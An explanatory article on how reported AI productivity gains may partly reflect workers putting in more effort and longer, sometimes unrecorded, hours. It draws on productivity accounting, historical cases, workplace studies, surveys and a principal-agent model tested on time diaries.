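# Labour intensification behind reported AI productivity gains

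## What counts as a productivity gain

Labour intensification, or work intensification, is a rise in the effort that people put into each hour of work, through a faster pace, more tasks at once or fewer pauses. Social scientists have studied it since the factories of the nineteenth century, because extra effort and better machines both raise output, and the usual statistics do not separate the two. Firms, workers and statistical agencies now report that artificial intelligence (AI) raises productivity, but some of the reported gain may come from people working harder or longer, or from a smaller staff doing the work of a larger one. The evidence on how much is mixed, since some workers use the time that AI saves them to rest.

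The OECD's manual for statistical offices, *Measuring Productivity* (2001), defines productivity as the ratio of a volume of output to a volume of inputs. Statisticians can count workers and, with more difficulty, hours, but they don't measure effort and they miss some of the work people do in the evening or at weekends. When people put in more effort or more uncounted hours, measured productivity rises.

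### Four sources of output

A firm's output is the product of four terms:

Y = A × E × H × N

In the equation Y = N × H × E × A, Y is output, N is the number of workers, and H is the hours each of them actually works, including any unrecorded or unpaid hours. E is effort per hour, set to 1 in the base period. A is efficiency, or output per unit of actual working time and effort. The equation holds by definition, because A is calculated by dividing Y by the other three terms. It doesn't explain why output changes, but any change in output must involve a change in at least one of the four terms. A faster pace raises E (intensification), a longer day raises H (work extension), and hiring raises N. The term "genuine gain" refers only to a rise in A.

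Y counts only output that someone can use. A programmer who writes twice as much code but leaves colleagues to repair half of it has not doubled Y. *The Fast and Spurious* (October 2025), a study of software developers, calls this apparent speed "spurious productivity". Developers produced code faster with generative AI, but the effort moved to debugging and review. One participant spent more time on reviews because "a couple teammates have adopted AI tools". The study predates the agents of 2026.

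A also reflects more than technology. Better software raises it, but so do greater skill, newer equipment, a well-run office and an easier batch of work.

The standard measures each divide Y by only some of the inputs, so the result still reflects the others. Output per worker is Y divided by N, which equals A × E × H, so it rises if each person works longer. Labour productivity is output divided by recorded hours. With R for recorded hours per worker, it equals A × E × (H/R), so it rises if people work harder or work hours that nobody records. The OECD prefers hours to headcounts because hours better measure labour input. Using hours accounts for recorded overtime, but not for harder work or unrecorded hours.

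Total factor productivity (TFP), which the OECD manual calls multifactor productivity, compares output with a bundle of inputs, usually labour and capital. Statisticians take the growth of output, subtract the growth of each input weighted by its share of income, and count the remainder as TFP growth. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, that TFP is a more direct measure of what an economy can produce than labour productivity, which also rises when firms give each worker more equipment. But if labour is measured in recorded hours, the remainder includes the effects of extra effort and unrecorded time. According to the OECD manual, it also includes learning-by-doing, changes in how fully firms use their capacity, and "measurement errors of all kinds". The San Francisco Fed's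 *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) lists more intensive use of existing workers and machines among the factors that boost output per hour. Utilisation-adjusted TFP removes an estimate of this effect.

Effort-adjusted productivity is A itself. It is the measure that best answers the question about AI, and no payroll can supply it.

### Ten workers, then eight

Ten people work 40 hours a week each and together make 1,000 units. Their firm brings in an AI tool and lets two of them go. The other eight still make 1,000 units. Each now works 46 hours a week, though payroll shows only 40, and works 5% harder in each hour than before.

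| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 units | 125 units | +25% |
| Labour productivity (output per recorded hour) | 2.50 units | 3.13 units | +25% |
| Output per true hour | 2.50 units | 2.72 units | +8.7% |
| Effort-adjusted productivity | 2.50 units | 2.59 units | +3.5% |

Recorded payroll hours fell from 400 to 320, but the eight people actually worked 368 hours, and the same work would have taken 386.4 hours at the old pace. The reported gain is therefore 1.25 = 1.035 (efficiency) × 1.05 (extra effort) × 1.15 (unrecorded hours). On a logarithmic scale, which makes the factors additive, unrecorded hours account for about 63% of the gain, extra effort for 22%, and efficiency for a little more than 15%.

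The firm's analyst would still overstate the gain by using total factor productivity (TFP) based on recorded labour. Suppose the firm's equipment has not changed and wages account for two-thirds of its income. Recorded labour has fallen by a fifth with no loss of output, so measured TFP rises by about 16%. If the labour input includes true hours and effort, TFP rises by 2.3%.

The owner still saves money, because the firm pays for 320 hours and gets what 400 used to produce. An accountant would be right to record that saving. The mistake is to credit the whole 25% gain in output per hour to the tool and expect the next tool to deliver another 25%.

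The measured gain depends heavily on the details of the example. If the payroll had recorded all 46 hours, labour productivity would have risen by 8.7%, with no change in what anyone did. If the two people who left were the slowest of the ten, part of the 3.5% comes from who stayed, and the tool contributed even less. Outsourcing also raises a firm's labour productivity on gross output, because a purchased service replaces its own staff, and the OECD manual warns against reading such a rise as a change in technology or efficiency. A subscription to an outside vendor's AI service has the same effect, and none of the four rows in the table subtracts its cost.

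### When effort falls

Labour productivity can also understate the gain from AI. If all ten people keep their jobs and their 40 recorded hours and still make 1,000 units, but a tool lets each of them rest for six of those hours, labour productivity does not change. Effort per hour falls to 0.85 of its old level, so A rises by about 18%. A statistician who had only output and hours would conclude that AI had done nothing, even though the workers had taken the whole gain as on-the-job leisure, meaning slack or rest during paid hours.

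There is some evidence against assuming that an hour saved with AI produces an extra hour's output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which users of generative AI estimated how much working time it saved them and how their output compared with a baseline of 100 before they had it. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.008, and a regression that controlled for demographics, occupation and industry found no link either. This does not show that people rested in the time they saved, as they may have moved on to other tasks or done the same ones better. Both figures are also workers' own estimates, so random error would pull the correlation towards zero.

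Both kinds of error can also affect national figures. US labour productivity jumped and then fell back during the Covid pandemic, and Syverson thinks most of that swing was probably spurious, because the mix of workers and businesses had changed and so had the rate at which firms used their workers.

### Telling harder work from better work

The distinction between A and E goes back to 1867, when Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, treated the length of the working day, the intensity of labour and the productiveness of labour as three separate magnitudes, which correspond closely to H, E and A. Greater intensity and greater productiveness both yield more goods in a day, but Marx separated them by how much labour each article takes. Greater productiveness reduces that amount, while greater intensity leaves it unchanged and packs more labour into the day. For the firm in the example, a unit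 took 24 minutes of work before the AI tool and takes 22 minutes by the clock afterwards, which is equivalent to about 23 minutes at the old pace.

Marx also described a case in which the machines stayed the same. Robert Gardner, who ran two large cotton mills in Preston, cut the working day from twelve hours to eleven in April 1844, and after about a year was getting the same output at the same cost. In the weaving department, where Marx found no change in the conditions of work, average weekly wages rose slightly, from 10 shillings 1½ pence to 10 shillings 3½ pence. If the mill paid by the piece at unchanged rates, output per hour rose by about 11% on the same looms. Marx attributed this to the weavers working more steadily and wasting less time, which filled in what he called the pores of the working day. The case is a very clear illustration of E rising while A stays constant, but it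 is weak evidence for the size of the effect because the wage comparison covers less than six months, from winter into summer, in one owner's mills.

The Preston weavers worked harder because their hours were shorter. Marx thought that beyond some point people could not work both longer and harder, at least in work they repeat day after day. The eight workers in the example are doing both, and may not be able to keep it up.

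Extension is the easier of the two to detect because diaries and log-in records show the extra hours. People who practise with a tool also waste fewer steps, which raises A even though the tool has not changed. Over a few weeks, this can look the same as a burst of effort, but only the gain from learning lasts once people return to their ordinary pace. Early figures also mislead because firms that adopt a new technology use paid hours for training and reorganisation, and standard accounts do not count the result as output. For this reason, Syverson expects measured productivity growth to be too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

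Technology and effort can also rise together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to a gain. The economist Francis Green (2000) proposed in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?* that many innovations are "effort-biased", meaning that they raise the productivity of people who work hard relative to people who do not. One Japanese factory put lights at each workstation. A green light meant that the worker had time to spare, amber meant that the worker was close to full capacity, and red stopped the line. Managers liked to see amber. In a call centre, software sends the next call as soon as the last one ends. The technology causes the extra output in both places, and the workers supply part of it by giving up their pauses. Better scheduling belongs in A and the lost pauses belong in E, but dividing a real call centre's gain between them requires a measure of effort.

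### Why effort is hard to observe

Effort, unlike hours, has no standard unit. In a cotton mill, the distance a worker walked could serve as a proxy. Lord Ashley, a campaigner for shorter hours, told the House of Commons in 1844 that following a pair of spinning machines through a twelve-hour day had meant walking 8 miles in 1815 and 20 miles in 1832, figures that Marx reprinted. Office work has no comparably simple physical measure of effort.

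The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly US release, lists the "effort of the work force" among many influences on output per hour but gives no separate figure for it. To measure hours, the bureau starts with those that employers pay for, subtracts paid leave, and adds off-the-clock work from a household survey. A national statistic would therefore include some of the six missing hours in the ten-worker example, to the extent that people report them, but would not account for the extra effort. In the second quarter of 2026, preliminary figures put US nonfarm labour productivity 2.2% higher than a year before, with output up 2.5% and hours up 0.2%. If everyone had worked 1% harder over that year, extra effort would account for nearly half of the gain, but the release would not show it.

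Researchers mostly have to measure effort by asking workers. Green defined intensification as a rise in "the proportion of effective labour performed for each hour of work", and his 2000 paper tested its causes on four British data sets. In a 1990 workplace survey, managers reported whether equipment or working practices had changed in the past three years, and worker representatives reported separately on the pace of work. Among representatives of manual workers, 36% described effort as "a lot higher" where something had changed, compared with 22% where nothing had. For non-manual workers, the figures were 49% and 33%. This association cannot prove that the changes caused the rise in effort, but the two sets of answers came from different people, so it doesn't just reflect one respondent's complaints. Green found no support for the popular explanation that job insecurity was driving people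 to work harder.

Asking people whether they work harder than they used to is a poor method because memory is especially unreliable on this point, as Green, Felstead and colleagues (2018) explain in *Work Intensity in Britain*. Their surveys instead put the same questions to a fresh sample every few years. They ask about hard work, speed and deadlines separately, because intensity takes different forms in different jobs. In 1992, some 32% of British workers strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard. By 2017, 46% did, and a shift towards more demanding occupations or industries did not explain the rise. In *Working Still Harder*, Green, Felstead and colleagues (2022) could account for about half (51%) of the intensification between 2001 and 2017 with technology, organisational change, growing demands to learn new things and the spread of self-employment.

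Green, Davies and colleagues report in *Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?* that by 2024 British work intensity had fallen back to its 2006 level, still well above that of 1992. In 1992, 21% of men spent three-quarters or more of their working time at high speed. By 2017 the figure had reached 44%, and in the latest survey it was down to 37%. Interviewers did the fieldwork in late 2023 and 2024, too early to capture any effects of the AI agents of 2026. But the decline shows that work does not always get more intense with each new generation of computers.

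Surveys of this sort show the direction of a change in effort much better than its size. No formula converts a rise in "strongly agree" answers into a value of 1.05 for E, and the 5% in the ten-worker example is invented. Marx also noticed that if intensity rises everywhere at once, the new pace becomes normal and people stop taking account of it. A worker's idea of "very hard" may shift with the pace of everyone nearby. An estimate of effort-adjusted productivity will therefore usually be a range, and sometimes we can conclude only that the true gain is smaller or larger than the reported one.

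### Harder work by choice and for pay

Whether a gain is genuine depends on which term of the identity it came from, not on whether anyone has been wronged. Felstead, Gallie and colleagues write in *Work Intensification in Britain* that hard work can be stressful and harmful, but also stimulating, rewarding and financially beneficial. Green wrote that the effects of intensification on employees' welfare were "not necessarily negative", and pointed out that real wages in Europe had mostly risen along with it. If employers had merely forced more work from a weakened workforce, one would expect pay to fall as effort rose.

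The British surveys partly show how far the extra effort is voluntary, because they measure the effort a job requires separately from what people give beyond that. Until 2012, about seven in ten workers said they put in a lot of effort beyond what was required. In the private sector, the share then fell by 7 points, to 63% in 2017, while Green and colleagues found that required effort was still edging upwards. The growth in Britain over these years was therefore in effort that jobs demanded. Workers also have less control over their work. The share with a great deal of influence over how they do their tasks fell from 46% in 2001 to 39% in 2024, according to Green and colleagues' study of the latest survey.

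Pay figures describe how the proceeds of extra output are divided, but not whether that output came from better tools or from people working harder. In the United States, real hourly compensation fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 while output per hour rose, and labour's share of output fell to 52.9%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, concluded that workers had been producing more all year without a proportional gain in real pay. A rise in pay would not rule out intensification either, since, as Marx argued, higher wages may still fall short of the added wear and tear on the worker.

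A team with a share in the profits might choose the 46-hour week and benefit from it. Its effort-adjusted productivity would rise by 3.5%, the same as if a manager had imposed those hours.

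## How AI tools raise the pace and scope of work

A tool that shortens every task can still leave people working harder, because it also changes how many tasks they take on. Suppose a worker spends 20 hours a week on five reports, and an AI tool cuts each report from four hours to one, saving her 15 hours. If she fills those 15 hours with new tasks at her usual pace, her output rises, her effort stays the same, and the productivity gain is genuine. Her effort rises only if the new tasks take more time than she saved and she has to hurry, or if she fits them into time she used to spend resting.

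### From a cheaper task to a higher norm

AI makes tasks easier to start. Most jobs include tasks nobody gets round to, such as building a small internal tool or running an analysis that would take a day. With AI, a person can describe the result they want in a few sentences and have a rough version within minutes, so many of these tasks become worth starting. A product manager who cannot program no longer has to wait for an engineer. But someone still has to specify each task, read the result and decide what to do with it, so people who start more tasks also have more unfinished ones to keep track of.

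An AI agent carries out a job of many steps by itself. Its user can start other agents while it works, so several tasks can run at once. Suppose an agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's attention. A person running one agent is busy a quarter of the time. With four agents, started at intervals, the person is busy all the time and produces four times as much, but no more per minute of attention. The first agent raised output per minute of attention, and the other three raised total output by filling the waits. In practice, four agents would do somewhat worse, because people need time to remember where they were each time they switch tasks.

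A prompt also takes less than a minute to write, so workers can write one in gaps that were too short for most older kinds of office work, such as the few minutes before a meeting.

Finally, managers and colleagues get used to the higher volume and plan around it. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for what happens when an employer sees how much a worker can produce and sets the next target at that level. The worker then can't return to the old pace without seeming to underperform. The extra effort also becomes harder to detect because it looks normal compared with the previous quarter.

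### The Berkeley study

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed much of this at a US technology company of about 200 people. From April to December 2025, they observed work two days a week and interviewed about forty people in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. The company offered all staff AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, ITPro reported in *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business that they started with no fixed hypothesis about whether AI increases or reduces work. She sat in on meetings and asked people what they now attempted that they would not have tried before.

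They found that work intensified in three ways. First, people's jobs became wider. Product managers wrote code, and researchers and designers took on engineering work, according to Tech Brew (2026). Staff found this empowering, and the company had less need to hire or bring in outside help. But it also gave engineers more work, because they had to review what colleagues in other departments had made by "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code).

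People also sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to them, so the day had fewer natural stopping points. *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that ActivTrak, which sells software that logs what people do on their computers, also found longer workday spans among AI users in a sample of 9,140 people.

People also worked on more tasks at once. Some wrote code by hand while an AI tool produced another version of it, some ran several agents, and some revived long-postponed tasks because AI could work on them in the background. They felt they had a partner, but they constantly switched attention and checked the AI's output. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this from his own work. He often runs two or three projects in parallel and gets a lot done, but after an hour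 or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

Ranganathan and Ye published these findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026 as research in progress, and no full paper appears to have followed by early December. They can show that people who are free to ignore an AI tool may use it to take on more work, and they can describe how this happens in more detail than a questionnaire could. But because they studied one company and had no comparison group, they can't tell how common this is or how much of it the tools caused. AI models improved considerably between April and December 2025, and the company's deadlines, staffing or plans may have changed in the same months. People who take up an optional tool may also like taking on work. Observation and interviews yield no figure for output or effort, so nobody can divide the company's gain between A and E.

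Ye was also more cautious about the higher norm than about the three forms of intensification. She told Counts that expectations "can gradually reset" until extra effort becomes standard, and that a vicious cycle "can form" in which higher output raises expectations, which push people to expand their work again. This is a warning about where the pattern may lead, and it needs evidence from other workplaces.

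### Evidence with closer comparisons

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a field study of 22 software developers, gives some support to the idea that using several AI tools at once is tiring. The developers completed assigned tasks and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. They rated it lower with AI than without, whether the tool suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. But they rated it higher when they used both tools than when they used code suggestions alone, and the researchers suspected that switching between the tools was the cause.

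The same developers then recorded their everyday work, with a different result. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) covers 445 of these tasks, 120 of them done with AI. The developers felt more productive on the tasks with AI but also reported a significantly higher cognitive load. AI may not have caused the load, since the developers may have turned to it when the work was hard. They used it for more than half of their development-heavy tasks and less often for collaboration. Both parts of the study involved suggestions and chat, which are much less demanding to supervise than a group of agents.

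Other research suggests that jobs do not always widen. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time with AI but showed no detectable change in their mix of tasks. It also cites a two-year study in which developers using a code-completion tool narrowed their work, spending more of their time on core coding and less on project management. However, code completion is of little use to a product manager who can't program, whereas newer tools let people at the Berkeley company take on parts of each other's jobs.

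In a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, 21% of people who use AI at work said it had led them to take on tasks they would not otherwise have done, and 27% said it had replaced some of their old tasks (the two groups may overlap), according to The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change*. Most AI users did not report any new tasks, so the Berkeley company looks unusual, or at least early.

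### Whether expectations rise elsewhere

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy et al., 2026) is the largest test outside the technology industry of whether productivity gains from AI raise what is expected of workers. It surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of those who had used generative AI, 79% said it had improved their productivity, but only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. At least half of the users therefore reported higher productivity without reporting higher expectations.

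Much of the 29% comes from South Africa, where more than half of users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other three regions. South Africans made up about 31% of surveyed users but more than half of those who reported higher expectations. Over 70% of South African users also said that generative AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with about 40% elsewhere.

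It is not clear why South Africa is so different. Its respondents were younger than the others and included more supervisors and technology workers. Nearly half of users in technology jobs reported higher expectations, compared with about 20% in other professions. But technology workers were only 11% of the South African sample, too few to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. South Africans also used the tools more often, half of them daily.

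Another possible explanation is that managers don't raise targets in response to AI use they don't know about. Just over half of the South African respondents said that their organisation had adopted AI. In the EU only 19% did, although 65% used generative AI themselves. A worker who chooses on her own to draft letters with ChatGPT can keep the time she saves, and she has a reason not to mention it if she expects her employer to give her more work. However, organisational adoption was nearly twice as high in the UK as in the EU, at 36%, and the share of users reporting higher expectations was still below 20% in both. If official adoption does raise expectations, these figures show it only in South Africa, the most extreme case.

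Esnaashari and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and did not weight the results to match each country's public workforce. They collected the answers in March 2025, a month before the Berkeley study began and well before the AI agents of 2026. Workers whose employers had only recently adopted AI tools may not yet have seen their workloads ratchet up.

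More recent surveys of office workers give higher figures, but they come from companies with products to sell. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. Among those who used AI, 46% said they were expected to handle more since starting to use it, and 5% said less, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). The poll also found that 45% of AI users spent at least an hour a week reviewing or fixing AI material from colleagues, the kind of knock-on work that the Berkeley engineers had complained of. Hubstaff did not weight its results either, and it relied only on the workers' own accounts.

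The company's interpretation of the poll deserves more caution than the figures. In its press release for the poll, *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026), Hubstaff concluded that the saved time was bringing neither relief to employees nor added output to employers. But of the people asked what they did with the time, 39% said they finished work earlier, which sounds like relief, and 26% said they put it towards additional tasks. Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, said that most organisations "aren't capturing it as capacity", and suggested that employers might use the findings when they plan their capacity for 2027. An employer who did so would be deliberately raising the amount of work it expects from employees.

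Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) reported in September that 57% of workers in Britain said AI had raised expectations of their output. The figure comes from a survey by Owl Labs, which makes video-conferencing equipment. It is about three times the share among British public sector users eighteen months earlier, but the two surveys asked different kinds of people different questions, so the gap can't be read as a trend. Expectations may also have risen quickly as the tools improved, or private employers may be more demanding than public ones. To identify a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same question every few years, as the British surveys of work intensity do.

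Work intensity can fall as well as rise, and in Britain it was lower in 2024 than in 2017. Gizmodo's report on the Berkeley study described productivity as a ratchet that only turns one way, which is therefore not true as a general rule. Norms can loosen again when people change jobs or employers compete for staff, although a worker may have to wait years for that.

### Extra work by choice and under pressure

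At the Berkeley company, people mostly expanded their own jobs, often without being asked. That differs from a manager setting a quota, even if the measured output is the same. People tend to choose tasks that interest them, and they can drop those tasks on a bad day if nobody has come to rely on them, whereas a quota still applies.

None of the AI surveys separates required from voluntary effort as clearly as the British surveys of work intensity do. A Hubstaff respondent who says more "is expected" of her may have been told so by her manager, or she may have noticed that her colleagues now answer within the hour. Technology workers do appear to worry about rising demands. In a 2026 survey by Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for people who build software products, 22% feared losing their job to AI, and far more feared having to do more for the same pay.

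Expectations may also concern skills, with no change in the amount of work. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), 72% of respondents said AI had considerably changed the skills expected in their roles. Learning to use a new tool takes effort, but it can raise A for years afterwards, so this figure should not count as evidence of a faster pace.

Some employers now judge staff partly on their AI use. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reported in December that bosses described AI as an appraisal issue. There is little good evidence on how many employers set formal targets for AI use or how those targets affect output. Unlike a target for output, a target for use can be met by using the tool where it doesn't help. Staff would then spend effort on prompts and corrections without producing more usable output, and measured productivity would fall.

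Bosses may also misjudge how much spare time their staff have. According to Cawley, bosses said AI had shortened their own working day, but most ordinary workers did not say the same. Esnaashari and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference, with 85% of supervisors reporting a productivity gain compared with 75% of other users. They suggested that supervisors do more drafting and summarising, where AI is most visibly useful. A manager who bases targets on her own experience with the tools could therefore ask too much of people whose work AI helps less.

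Pressure can build up without any target. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, described few layoffs but less hiring. If a team doesn't replace a colleague who leaves, its members may widen their jobs because nobody else is there to do the work, and an observer could easily mistake this for enthusiasm. At AI companies the pressure can be extreme. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). But these companies are racing to release new models, so their employees' hours are weak evidence of how AI tools affect an ordinary office.

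### Broader work as better work

Many people would object that a wider job is often a better one. A product manager who can build a working prototype doesn't have to explain her idea to an engineer and wait two weeks for the result. She has gained an ability, and if the prototype is good, the firm gets more from each hour she works. That is a rise in A, not intensification. The *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) from Microsoft, which sells AI tools for offices, argues more generally that as agents carry out more of the work, people have more room to direct it and make the decisions.

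In a survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 67% of generative AI users said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work, more than twice the share who said it had raised expectations. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reported for the polling firm Gallup that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, and that most had noticed no change in mental effort. Frequent users would probably notice if AI generally made work as dense as it became at the Berkeley company.

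Jabra, which sells headsets and conference equipment, also presents broader work as good news. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 85% of the more than 6,000 knowledge workers Jabra surveyed worldwide were doing more of at least one type of work than a year before. About half spent more time on creative work, and about half on strategic planning. Only 35% said any part of their work had shrunk, so at least half of the respondents had taken on more of some work without cutting back on any. Unless they had slack to use up, they must have been working longer, working faster or doing several things at once. But some may have misremembered how they worked a year earlier, and the comparison doesn't show that AI was responsible, because much else can change in a job over a year.

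People who enjoy the wider work may have had better jobs to begin with. Jones (2026) reported in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that US employees who use AI described gains in speed and creativity in another Gallup survey, but were also more likely than others to hold good jobs already. In software, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that those who benefit tend to be senior developers in richer countries. Senior developers can usually choose which of the new tasks to take on, while junior developers are more likely to review the resulting code.

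The same person can also feel both satisfaction and strain. While people at the Berkeley company were prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. When Ye asked them to describe their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Survey results may therefore depend on whether people are asked if AI makes work more enjoyable or how they feel at the end of the week.

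Ranganathan and Ye advise companies to agree on an "AI practice" rather than give up the tools. It would include short pauses before major decisions, batches of AI output in place of constant notifications, and protected time for colleagues to talk to each other. These measures would slow the pace while leaving people free to try work outside their old jobs. A company could test them by introducing them in some teams and comparing those teams' output and errors with those of the other teams, which would also provide the comparison group that the original study lacked.

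## Why AI can lengthen the working day

A tool that saves time can lead people to work less or to work more. Suppose a freelance translator earns $40 an hour for 40 hours a week, and AI lets her translate fast enough to earn $60 an hour. She could make her old $1,600 in under 27 hours and take the rest of the week off. But each hour off now costs her $60 instead of $40, which is a reason to take fewer. Economists call the pull towards free time the income effect and the pull towards work the substitution effect, and they can't tell from theory alone which is stronger.

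Most people work for an employer, who influences how much of the productivity gain they receive and how closely they are monitored. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard model of this relationship and tested it on two decades of American time diaries. They found longer hours in occupations more exposed to AI, though their largest estimate is based on limited data.

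### A model of pay and hours

In a principal-agent model, a firm (the principal) wants effort from a worker (the agent) but can't observe that effort directly. It sees only her output, X, which also depends on luck. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under certain assumptions, the best contract is a straight line:

pay = α + βX

Here α is a fixed sum and β is the worker's share of what she produces. A salesperson's commission is an obvious example of β, while an office worker's β comes mostly from the chance of a bonus or promotion.

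Let a be the worker's effort, which Jiang and colleagues measure as working time. Expected output is γa, where γ is the output from one unit of effort, and luck adds noise with variance σ². The burden of effort on the worker is ½ka², so each extra hour of work is harder on her than the last. Her risk aversion is r.

One more unit of effort earns her βγ and costs her ka. She works until the two are equal, which gives a = βγ/k. The firm chooses β knowing this. A larger share makes her work more, but it also makes her pay depend more on luck, and the firm has to compensate her for that risk. The best compromise is:

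β = γ² / (γ² + krσ²)

The paper prints the share as 1/(1 + krσ²), which is the same expression with γ set to 1. Setting γ to 1 does not change the direction of the predictions about AI.

If AI makes an hour of work more productive, people work more hours. When γ (the productivity of an hour of work), k, r and σ² all equal 1, the worker gets half of her output and her working time, a, is 0.5. If AI then raises γ by 20%, her share rises to 0.59 and her working time rises by 42%. Her output rises by 70%, although efficiency (the A in Y = A × E × H × N) rises by only 20%. If AI instead takes over what the worker used to contribute, γ falls and she works fewer hours.

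Better monitoring also lengthens hours. Software that logs activity, or compares a worker's results with her colleagues', lets the firm separate effort from luck more accurately. Halving σ² in the same example raises the worker's share from a half to two-thirds and her working time by a third. Output also rises by a third, but output per hour does not change. A firm that tracked output per worker would see a large gain from its AI system, but all of it would come from longer hours. This effect should be absent among self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them.

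The income effect shortens hours only if workers keep part of the gain. The simple model has no income effect, so a worker with better outside offers gets a larger α and works just as long. Jiang and colleagues therefore use more general preferences, in which people want more leisure as they become better off. Greater bargaining power then reduces working time under assumptions they consider reasonable, though not under all assumptions. Hours should rise most where workers have few other employers to choose from, or where competition forces firms to pass the gain on to customers. By this reasoning, the fall in labour's share of US output to a record low in 2026 would leave little income effect to hold hours down.

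### Twenty years of time diaries

The American Time Use Survey asks people to account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. It includes work that employers' records can miss, such as answering email at 10 p.m., so it comes closer to true hours. Jiang and colleagues used diaries from 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, collected between 2004 and 2023. They left out the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than people who invent it. They multiplied each day's work by seven to get a weekly figure, which averaged 35.2 hours, including days off and some people without a job.

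The survey doesn't ask about AI, so the researchers estimated how much it could affect each occupation. They took the most-cited 1% of AI patents from each year, about 9,000 in total, and had one of OpenAI's language models score how closely each patent matched the tasks of each occupation. They added up the scores over five years and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. Management analysts and electrical engineers rank near the top, and barbers and dancers near the bottom. The language model also judged that the patent would help workers do their tasks in 77% of the pairings and replace them in 19%. Bank tellers and data entry clerks rank high on exposure to AI but low on how much it helps them.

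A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work and 1.55 fewer hours of leisure a week. But management analysts may always have worked longer than barbers, so Jiang and colleagues also compared each occupation with itself in other years. The extra work then fell to 1.15 hours, or about one hour when they excluded unemployed people. The lost leisure came from activities such as relaxing, travelling and extra sleep, while recreational screen time hardly changed.

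To study the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, they compared 8,148 diaries from 2022 and 2023. They used a separate score, built by other economists, for the share of an occupation's tasks that ChatGPT could help people do more effectively. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this score was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week, or nearly 11% of the average, and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. They found the increase only in occupations where people had usually worked less than 45 hours a week in 2021. People with longer weeks may have had no more time to give, but their group contained only 925 diaries, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

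Family duties such as collecting children may also limit how much AI lengthens the working day. Greater exposure to AI went with slightly shorter hours among people whose husband or wife worked the longest hours, and with longer hours among the rest.

### Tests of the explanation

The pay data are consistent with people working longer because AI makes their time more valuable. Within occupations, a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile in how much AI helps workers was associated with 1.3 more hours of work a week and 2.3% higher hourly wages. If people had worked longer mainly because they feared AI would replace them, wages would more likely have stagnated.

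To test whether monitoring lengthens the working day, Jiang and colleagues studied the shift to remote work in 2020, when many employers bought software to supervise staff at home. They took 65 occupations that could be done remotely and had a language model rate how easily AI could direct, evaluate and discipline workers in each. Across the whole economy, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks scored high on this measure, while clergy and dentists scored low. After 2020, an interquartile rise in the score was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week among employees. The association held for directing and evaluating workers, but the estimate for discipline was too imprecise to support a conclusion. There was no significant relationship among the self-employed, as the theoretical model predicts.

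That comparison with the self-employed is the best part of the monitoring test, because a general pandemic shock to remote work would probably have changed their hours too. But they make up only about a tenth of the survey's respondents, so the test could have missed a real effect. The score also describes what AI could monitor, not which firms installed the software. Reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, offer some support. People in more exposed occupations complained more often about surveillance, with an interquartile rise in exposure linked to an increase of about 9% of the average number of complaints. They also rated work-life balance lower, but by only 0.025 points on a five-point scale.

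Bargaining power made a larger difference. In occupations and states where employers had many vacancies relative to staff, the increase in weekly hours was 2.9 hours smaller than elsewhere. Since the increase elsewhere was only about two hours, workers whom employers struggled to replace did not work longer weeks. Another measure, based on how many firms employed people in an occupation, showed a difference in the same direction, but of only 0.75 hours and with weaker statistical support. The increase was also 1.55 hours smaller in industries where a few firms dominated sales and so had more profit to share. A measure of how much firms' products differed from their rivals' gave a smaller and statistically insignificant difference.

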